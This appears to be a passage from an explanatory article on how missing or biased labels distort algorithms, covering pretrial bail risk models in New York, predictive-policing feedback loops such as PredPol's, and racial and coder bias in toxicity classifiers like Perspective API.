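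In one of the study's policy simulations, an algorithm reduced crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers found that an algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. The exact figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because an algorithm that keeps the jail population constant must release some people whom judges detained, and the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes.

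Rambachan later examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The article's claim that algorithms would therefore be 20% more accurate doesn't follow, because the figure is the share of judges who make these mistakes.

### Measuring discrimination without the missing outcomes

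The same variation can show how much of the racial gap in release rates is due to the judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) wanted to compare Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime if released. Nobody knows a detained defendant's potential, but the researchers showed that they needed only the average for each racial group.

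If a judge released everybody, the share of her Black defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be the average risk for all Black defendants, and the same would be true for white defendants. No judge does this, but some release 85% or more of defendants. The researchers looked at how the misconduct rate changes from stricter to more lenient judges, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

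A hypothetical example shows how they used the result. A judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and releases 77 of the white defendants and 70 of the Black defendants. In each group, 21 of those released commit misconduct. In this example, the extended trends give an average risk of 35% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap in release rates |
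|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 77 of 100 released | 70 of 100 released | 7.0 points |
| Would commit misconduct | 21 of 35 released | 21 of 40 released | 7.5 points |
| Would not | 56 of 65 released | 49 of 60 released | 4.5 points |

Overall, 37.5% of her defendants would commit misconduct, so the weighted average of the last two gaps is about 5.6 points. The other 1.4 points of the 7-point gap come from the difference in average risk.

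The real data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Among defendants in the same court at the same time, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the rate for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues attributed 4.2 points, or 62% of the gap, to judges treating people with the same misconduct potential differently. They estimated that 87% of judges contributed to this disparity. When they also adjusted for criminal history and type of charge, the 4.2 points fell by 0.7 points. An ordinary study that controls for criminal history would therefore miss some of the disparity, because a judge can disadvantage Black defendants by relying on their longer records.

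These estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, although several ways of extending it gave similar results. They also assume that rearrests accurately reflect misconduct, so the study treats any effect of unequal policing on measured misconduct as a real difference in behavior. The study was designed to isolate what happens at the bail hearing, not to measure discrimination in the whole system.

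The researchers then looked for causes and found both racial bias and statistical discrimination (judging people by their group's average risk). Judges also had less precise information about Black defendants' risk. New York's judges therefore do not fit Rambachan and Roth's simple model, in which judges just set a different threshold for each race.

### A bail algorithm trained on released defendants

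An algorithm can have the same fault as the judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Dobbie, Arnold and Hull found that both a machine-learning model and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants in New York, although neither had race in its training data. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), by the same researchers, looks for the source of this discrimination.

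Their conventional model was a regression on 12 facts about a defendant's criminal history and current charge, trained only on people whom judges had released. Its scores were 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For a regression like this,

racial gap in scores = sum over inputs of (weight on the input × racial gap in the input),

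where both gaps compare people with the same misconduct potential. Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, for example, and the model gave such convictions a positive weight.

To remove the gap, the researchers subtracted the average racial difference in each input from Black defendants' records before training the model. If Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, the researchers subtract half a conviction from each Black defendant's total. This resembles what Mayson did informally in New Orleans when she gave less weight to a Black man's arrests. The researchers warn that the adjustment could be open to legal challenge because it uses race explicitly.

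They also corrected for the missing outcomes, again by extending trends from lenient judges. This correction alone reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap in scores. Adjusting the inputs as well eliminated the gap and left the error 12.1% below the conventional model's. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, and the fairness adjustment slightly reduced it, though the researchers call the combined result a rare "free lunch".

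These results suggest that selective labels harmed accuracy much more than racial equality in this setting. If biased release decisions had made Black defendants look much safer than they were, correcting for those decisions should have widened the gap in scores. The gap did not widen, but this is only weak evidence against bias reversal, because the model did not use race and the theorem gives no firm prediction when the other inputs reveal race only partly.

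### When no one assigns cases by chance

Many agencies have no rota like New York's. Their analysts can instead assume that, apart from chance, the recorded facts explain who has a label. If judges release one in four people with a certain record, the analyst can count each released person four times, to represent the three who were detained as well. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Such estimators are called doubly robust because they give the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. The method also allows for a model that will be used on a different population from the one it was trained on. But it fails if judges act on information missing from the records, which is the situation that produces bias reversal.

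A more cautious approach is to calculate a range of possible values. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy let the analyst limit how much people whose outcomes are unknown may differ from people with the same recorded characteristics whose outcomes are known. The method then calculates the highest and lowest values of a predicted risk or a measure of accuracy that are consistent with that limit. The release and misconduct rates in the 2024 study of New York illustrate the simplest form of this approach.

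| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 69% | 76% |
| Misconduct among those released | 34% | 27% |
| Average risk of all defendants, with no assumption | 23% to 54% | 21% to 45% |
| Average risk if detained people are 1 to 1.5 times as risky | 34% to 39% | 27% to 30% |

Either group could have the higher average risk if the analyst makes no assumption, but under the assumption in the last row, Black defendants have the higher measured risk throughout the range. This conclusion depends partly on the limit of 1.5, and an analyst would need some evidence for that limit, such as the results of lenient judges.

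Missing labels can also hide unfairness. Suppose a bank accepts 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 40 of the 50 repay in both. The bank appears to treat the groups alike, but if 10 of the rejected applicants in one group would have repaid and 30 in the other, it accepted 80% of the first group's reliable borrowers and only 57% of the second's. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this by using a model to predict the missing labels before measuring the disparity. That model learns only from accepted applicants, so its predictions about rejected ones may be wrong and hide the same unfairness.

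Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an agency could replace its algorithm with a better one. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by how close the groups are to receiving each decision equally often. Only accuracy depends on the outcomes missing from the data. Sometimes the available data show that the current algorithm cannot be among the best, whatever the missing outcomes are. In those cases they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer mistakes for both groups without being less fair.

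Such a result could matter in court. American employment law can prohibit a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. The October 2026 draft is theoretical, and its software and applications are still in development. Its guarantee covers missing outcomes but not mismeasured ones such as rearrest.

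## Predictions that shape the next round of data

Once police use a model to plan patrols, its predictions affect which offences they find, and records of those offences become new training data. If the first records overstate crime in one district, officers will go there more often, find more crime and add to the overstatement. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Selective labels cause an error in a single round of data, which a feedback loop can repeat or enlarge every day.

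Most research on the loop concerns place-based systems, which predict where crime will happen, not who will commit it. The best known is PredPol, which almost sixty American cities used in 2015. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, explains how it works. The software divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and calculates a score for each one before every police shift:

score = μ + sum over past crimes in the square of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime).

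Here μ is the square's long-run crime rate. Each recorded crime raises the square's score by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω, much as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. The squares with the highest scores go on the officers' maps. The formula does not use race, but it also does not account for patrol time, so ten crimes found in ten patrols count the same as ten found in a hundred.

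### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and a patrol in either has a 10% chance of finding an offence. For now, assume that crimes enter the records only when a patrol finds them. Police make 100 patrols per round. They used to patrol A more heavily, so their records show 60 offences there and 40 in B. The table shows the average result of two ways of using the records.

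| After round | Records in A and B, all patrols to the leader | A's share | Records in A and B, patrols split in proportion | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 and 40 | 64% | 66 and 44 | 60% |
| 2 | 80 and 40 | 67% | 72 and 48 | 60% |
| 3 | 90 and 40 | 69% | 78 and 52 | 60% |
| 10 | 160 and 40 | 80% | 120 and 80 | 60% |

If all patrols go to the area with more recorded crime, nobody visits B, and A's lead grows until almost all recorded crime is there. Splitting the patrols in proportion to recorded crime keeps A's lead from growing but does not correct the original error. A gets 60% of the patrols, so 60% of recorded crime is there too, which seems to justify sending 60% of the patrols there again.

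In practice, whether officers find crime also depends on luck. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime, in one colour for district A and another for district B. Each day in the model, the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

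When the two crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls eventually settles down, but at a value determined by chance. That value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts:

long-run share of A ~ Beta(starting records in A, starting records in B).

The correct share of the patrols for A is 50% in every case. From a start of 60 and 40, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. From a start of 3 and 2, it could settle almost anywhere. A then has an 18% chance of ending up with more than 80% of the patrols, and B has a 31% chance of ending up with more than A.

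If the crime rates differ at all, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the district with more crime, even if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. This can take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records and police find crimes at exactly the expected rates, they must find about 150,000 more across the two districts before the higher-crime district has two-thirds of the records. One officer making one patrol a day would take about 4,000 years to find that many.

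The skew develops much faster if the crime rates are further apart, or if the system discards old records, as PredPol does, so that each new one carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, virtually all patrols were going to the district with more drug use, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' total.

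The researchers call this a failure because they think a district's share of patrols should match its share of crime. A police chief might reasonably prefer to concentrate patrols where crime is highest, but would still need to know how much crime there was elsewhere, and the records would no longer show that.

### Reported crimes and a correction

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of the crime reports in police records, and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Ensign and colleagues separate incidents the public reports from incidents police discover. Residents of district B can still call the police when no officer patrols there. If residents of both districts report crime equally reliably, their calls will gradually correct the false lead in the example.

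If the districts have different amounts of crime, some distortion remains. For the two Oakland districts, giving reports and discoveries equal weight in the researchers' formula sends 60% of patrols to the one with more crime, when the correct share is 57%. The researchers emphasise that reports cannot remove the loop entirely, but this error is small compared with sending every patrol to one district. The error may be larger in practice, since their simulation of PredPol's algorithm seemed prone to the loop even with many reports.

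Their correction gives less weight to crimes found where police were more likely to be looking. In the example, A gets 60% of the patrols and B gets 40%, so the agency keeps each crime found in A with a probability of 40% and each one found in B with a probability of 60%. On average, it keeps 2.4 of the 6 crimes found in A and 2.4 of the 4 found in B, so the new data show equal crime in both. This follows the same principle as counting each released defendant several times to represent those whom judges detained.

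An agency can apply this filter to its records without access to the software's code. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the filtered predictions were noisy but stayed around the correct ratio for Oakland. The method requires some patrols in every district, because an agency that sends every officer to A has no finds from B to keep. It also assumes that officers notice the same fraction of crime wherever they patrol. If they search people more aggressively in A, the filtered records will still overstate crime there.

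### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes, which police mostly discover themselves. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use appeared fairly evenly spread, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

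Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have had police sent to their areas at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm was only repeating a pattern already in the records, without a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crime to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the others then grew wider than it did with the original records.

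PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests in its predictions. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the analysis used drug crime because a health survey offered an independent measure of it. She adds that the records also included reports that had not led to an arrest. Another objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing.

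She also points out that the simulated loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use. However, it relies on the assumed 20% increase, and the simulation leaves out any crime that the patrols deter. The study is good evidence that drug records misrepresent drug use and that PredPol's formula would reproduce the error, but it doesn't show what happened in any city that used the software because, as The Markup (2021) noted, it involved no actual predictions.

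### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, researchers tested an algorithm on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Every day, the algorithm and a human analyst each drew a map with twenty boxes where burglary, car theft or theft from cars seemed most likely. The researchers chose at random which map the officers received, and the officers did not know which one it was. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests on days when officers received the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they received the analyst's. The table combines the paper's figures for the three divisions, counting only Black, Latino and white people and adjusting for a difference in the number of days.

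| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Share who were Black or Latino | 86% | 87% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Share who were Black or Latino | 88% | 90% |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests across the divisions or inside the boxes, but arrests of Black and Latino people inside the boxes rose from 149 to 294. The researchers attribute the increase to the algorithm's accuracy in picking places with more crime, and reported crime in the boxes also roughly doubled.

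The trial shows that replacing the analyst with the algorithm made little difference to who was arrested, but it cannot show that either was unbiased. If both sent officers to neighbourhoods that police had long watched too closely, or if officers arrested Black people more readily wherever they patrolled, the two columns would still match. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not indicate whether the arrests were systematically biased.

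The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two maps alternated at random by day, so crimes found on days using one map could later enter the records that shaped both. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) notes that the analysis did not examine where police became concentrated after long use. A strong loop was unlikely in any case, because the algorithm relied on crimes that victims usually report.

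PredPol's founders carried out this research, so independent evidence is especially valuable. Jabri's 2023 study examined a large American jurisdiction that, in November 2019, changed which crimes PredPol used. The software kept generating the old boxes but no longer showed them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes.

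They also widened the racial gap in arrests. For serious violence, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, the evidence that arrests of Black people rose was weaker. These results do not necessarily contradict the Los Angeles trial, which had too few arrests inside the boxes to detect a modest change.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglaries, fewer are recorded, and the software will tend to send officers elsewhere. But if patrols uncover traffic offences and the software uses them as data, it will tend to send officers back to the same places.

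### When victims report unequally

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) shows that using victims' reports instead of arrests does not remove the problem, although companies often cite this practice to defend their systems. The paper uses a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's districts.

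In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime and 13% of those had reported it, so about 2.3% of residents would appear in police records as victims. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those had reported it, which gives 3.6%. Kennedy therefore looks more dangerous in these records, although a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then removed the unreported crimes. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on what was left and had it pick the city's 50 most dangerous one-kilometre squares each day. Usaquén received 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have, while Kennedy received 126.1%. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported the crime, a square needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be picked. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar disparities,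 so they come mainly from the data.

Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model still often picked the wrong squares within a district. Correcting that would require a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough to provide one. Surveys also usually record where victims live, not where the crimes happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest check, comparing an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An agency can use an unusual pattern to decide where to investigate but, according to the paper, not as an estimate of missing crime.

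The Bogotá errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts, while the districts with too many hot spots ranged from middle class to poor. Other cities may differ, but this result is a reason not to assume that underreporting always hides crime in poor areas.

The simulation has no feedback loop, because its patrols do not affect crime or reporting. Real patrols may affect both. Residents who see the police as fair are more willing to report crime, according to research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025). Akpinar and colleagues cite evidence that people the police have stopped or questioned are less likely to report later crimes, especially if they are Black or poor. Heavy patrols could therefore reduce reports from a neighbourhood and make it look safer than it is.

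### Systems in use

Some police forces have used predictive software for years, but evidence on its effects is still limited. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined actual PredPol predictions. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software sent police to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population. This shows who would have experienced the extra patrols, but real differences in crime could produce the same pattern, so it does not establish that the predictions were wrong.

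The benefits are also uncertain. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that more rigorous tests had produced weaker results. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. The review also noted that the most favourable study, which reported the original Los Angeles results, had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

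Abandoning the software would not necessarily end the feedback. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, which began using predictive policing around 2018, and found that both PredPol's algorithm and simpler maps of past crime produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When the simulation used all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland.

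In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as deployed and lists feedback loops as a risk of such tools. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November 2026. According to UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026), the inquiry will examine whether new tools deliver their intended benefits. The document mentions facial recognition and the sorting of calls, but not crime prediction.

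Systems that target people can create a similar loop. In 2013 Chicago police visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, because he was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" based partly on arrest data. If such attention leads to more arrests, it can keep people on the list. According to an investigation by the news site 404 Media, summarised on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Successful searches alone would not prove that the units' profiles work, because searches of other drivers might have succeeded just as often.

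## Toxicity labels and the people who assign them

A label such as "toxic" records only what someone thought of a comment, whereas an arrest record shows that something happened, even if it is a poor guide to offending. Websites use classifiers trained on toxicity labels to score new comments, so that moderators can hide the worst ones or review them first. The people who assign the labels, called coders, influence these scores much as police officers influence a model trained on arrests.

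### From a comment to a score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day.

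*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early model that Jigsaw trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Coders decided whether each comment was toxic, meaning "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make you leave the discussion. The dataset's makers combined several coders' answers into one label per comment. A neural network then learned which patterns of words went with the toxic label, so that it could score any new comment between 0 and 1.

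Part of that definition is a prediction, like the prediction that a defendant will be rearrested. But nobody recorded whether these comments drove anyone away, so the label is only a coder's guess. Such guesses may often be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also point out that Perspective's instructions let coders mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, whereas its published definition requires both.

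According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would see the comment as toxic. On this reading, the score predicts what coders would say, so it depends on who they are. Suppose 80% of one group of people and 40% of another would call a certain comment toxic. If 85% of the coders come from the first group, a perfect classifier will give the comment a score of 0.74. If only half do, the score will be 0.60.

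Hartmann and colleagues think even this reading is too generous, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of comments that was half toxic. In such a set, four in five comments scoring 0.8 would be toxic. On Wikipedia's talk pages, where about 10% of comments were labelled toxic, the share would be only about 30%, other things being equal. A website that deletes everything above 0.8 could be deleting mostly non-toxic comments.

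### African American English

Toxic comments are rare, so researchers usually find comments for coders to label by searching for suspicious words rather than sampling at random. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examined five datasets of tweets. Four came entirely from such searches, and the fifth combined a random sample with tweets containing words from a list of hate terms.

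These searches can pick up too much African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset, then ran all five on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and by people who wrote mostly in "white-aligned" English. A program estimated the dialect from word patterns it had learned by matching the locations of tweets to census data on race. The table gives the share of tweets that received each label.

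| Training data | Coders | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 tweets, 2016 | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 tweets, 2016 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 24,783 tweets, 2017 | US crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 20,360 tweets, 2017 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 91,951 tweets, 2018 | Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

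The classifier trained on activists' labels flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) for sexism almost twice as often as other tweets, even though activists might seem likely to give fairer labels than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

Some of the gap comes from vocabulary. One form of the n-word, which many Black Americans use in a friendly way, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 crowd workers' labels classified 58% of these AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, however, the classifier trained on the 2018 data classified 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

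These comparisons are weaker evidence of bias than the table suggests, because they do not show that the coders treated similar tweets differently. But a classifier that often labels friendly uses of the n-word as hate speech makes a serious mistake, even if it treats white users no better.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that the more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely crowd workers were to have labeled it "offensive" in the 2017 dataset (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the 2018 dataset (0.35). The team trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets from the same dataset. Among tweets not labeled "offensive", the first classifier classified 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second classifier's false positive rates for "abusive"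 were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned ones.

This problem doesn't show up in the first classifier's overall accuracy, which was 94.3% on the AAE tweets and 87.5% on the white-aligned ones. Those figures imply that at least seven in eight of the AAE test tweets had the "offensive" label, so the classifier could be right most of the time by calling nearly every AAE tweet offensive. The false positive rates are also calculated as if the coders' labels were correct, so they don't reflect any bias that the classifier shares with the coders.

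Sap and colleagues tested whether the coders were part of the cause by collecting new ratings for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of ratings of AAE tweets that were a plain "yes".

| What coders considered | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
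|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered coders' ratings of how offensive the tweets could be to anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered their ratings of how offensive they found the tweets themselves. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the tweets were the same and only the instructions changed. It shows that many coders judged the tweets more harshly without context. It does not show which ratings were right, and some coders may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of all the coders were white.

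### When the labels are right and the classifier is wrong

A classifier can also learn a false signal from correct labels. Dixon and colleagues noticed that early versions of Jigsaw's model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic. Even if the coders had labeled every comment correctly, the model would still have learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

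To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing them so that "gay" and similar words would no longer appear disproportionately in toxic text. They tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting words for different groups into the same harmless and abusive templates. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences but barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

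The team needed hardly any new labels for this remedy because almost any passage from an encyclopaedia is harmless. Bias against AAE is harder to fix because extra tweets labelled by the same coders would carry the same bias.

### What coders believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports that coders' political and racial attitudes also affect their ratings. The researchers asked 641 American crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English (AAE) and five expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The researchers did not define "offensive" or "racist" because they wanted the coders' own reactions.

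The coders then answered questions about themselves. Some came from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire that measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities. The table shows how several attitudes correlated with the ratings. A dash means the researchers reported no significant correlation.

| Coder's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
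|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

The correlation of −0.57 means that people who scored higher on the racism scale tended to see less racism in the anti-Black posts. Squaring it gives about 0.33, so differences in these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in coders' average ratings. A developer who hired coders without asking about their attitudes could therefore get quite different labels from different pools of workers.

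A coder's race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black coders rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average and white coders rated them 3.59, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Contrary to what the researchers expected, Black and white coders also found the AAE posts about equally offensive, so hiring more Black coders would not necessarily have changed those labels.

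The evidence about AAE is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that people with racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the correlation is 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. That correlation is also with ratings of how racist the posts were. No attitude was significantly related to how offensive coders found them, though the correlation with conservative politics (0.08) narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The researchers suggest that some people may consider any sign of race in a post to be racist.

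A second study was closer to how real datasets are made. In it, 173 coders rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black coders rated each post. Coders with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. This time, conservatives also rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But many of those posts may have contained swearing or slurs, so the coders were not necessarily reacting to the dialect.

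Both studies used only American crowd workers. They report associations between raters' characteristics and their ratings, so they don't show that changing someone's beliefs would change their ratings. The experiment with dialect information supports a causal claim because the researchers decided what each coder saw, but they could not assign beliefs in the same way.

The researchers also compared the ratings of the 571 posts with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of coders with more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the other coders, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, the scores matched the racism ratings of women and of people with strict views on correct English more closely than those of other coders.

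The paper concludes that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts the same way people with racist beliefs do. That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether either is too low. Also, Perspective predicts toxicity, while the coders rated racism. The researchers call this comparison a pilot study.

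### Coders from the group under attack

One response to such findings is to ask members of the group that a post is about whether it is toxic. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had 828 American coders rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. A language model had written the original posts for an earlier dataset, and the researchers used another model to add an imaginary conversation around many of them. For each post, three members of the group in question (in-group coders) and three people from outside it judged whether the post would be toxic to that group.

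In-group coders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. For most groups, it was more often the outsiders who saw harm when the two disagreed. Posts about Asian people were the main exception. Labels from outsiders can therefore lead a classifier to remove too many posts about one group and too few about another.

Suvarna and colleagues treated the in-group label as correct and tested ten existing systems against it. Perspective matched the label 58.6% of the time, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6%, and the best language model, GPT-o4-mini, 69.7%. These results are poor, because about 40% of the posts were toxic and labeling every post non-toxic would have been right about 60% of the time. Much newer language models have since replaced those tested and may do better.

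The researchers also trained the same model three times on the same posts with different labels. Its accuracy was 75.2% with in-group labels, 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. They conclude that in-group labels may be more reliable. But they tested all three versions against in-group labels, which gave the version trained on those labels an advantage. Its lead over the majority-vote version was also only about two of the 669 test posts.

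Group membership does not determine what counts as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, an older study, found that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, all else being equal. *ModelCitizens* found that outsiders saw more harm in posts about LGBTQ+ people than LGBTQ+ people did. The findings are compatible because the first concerns people's own reactions to comments in general, while the second concerns posts about a particular group. But a developer who relied on only one could draw the wrong conclusion about which annotators are stricter.

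Members of the same group also disagree, especially about slurs that some have reclaimed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQ+ and female coders to judge posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was low on every question, and in a few cases worse than chance. One reason was missing context, as when two people read a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

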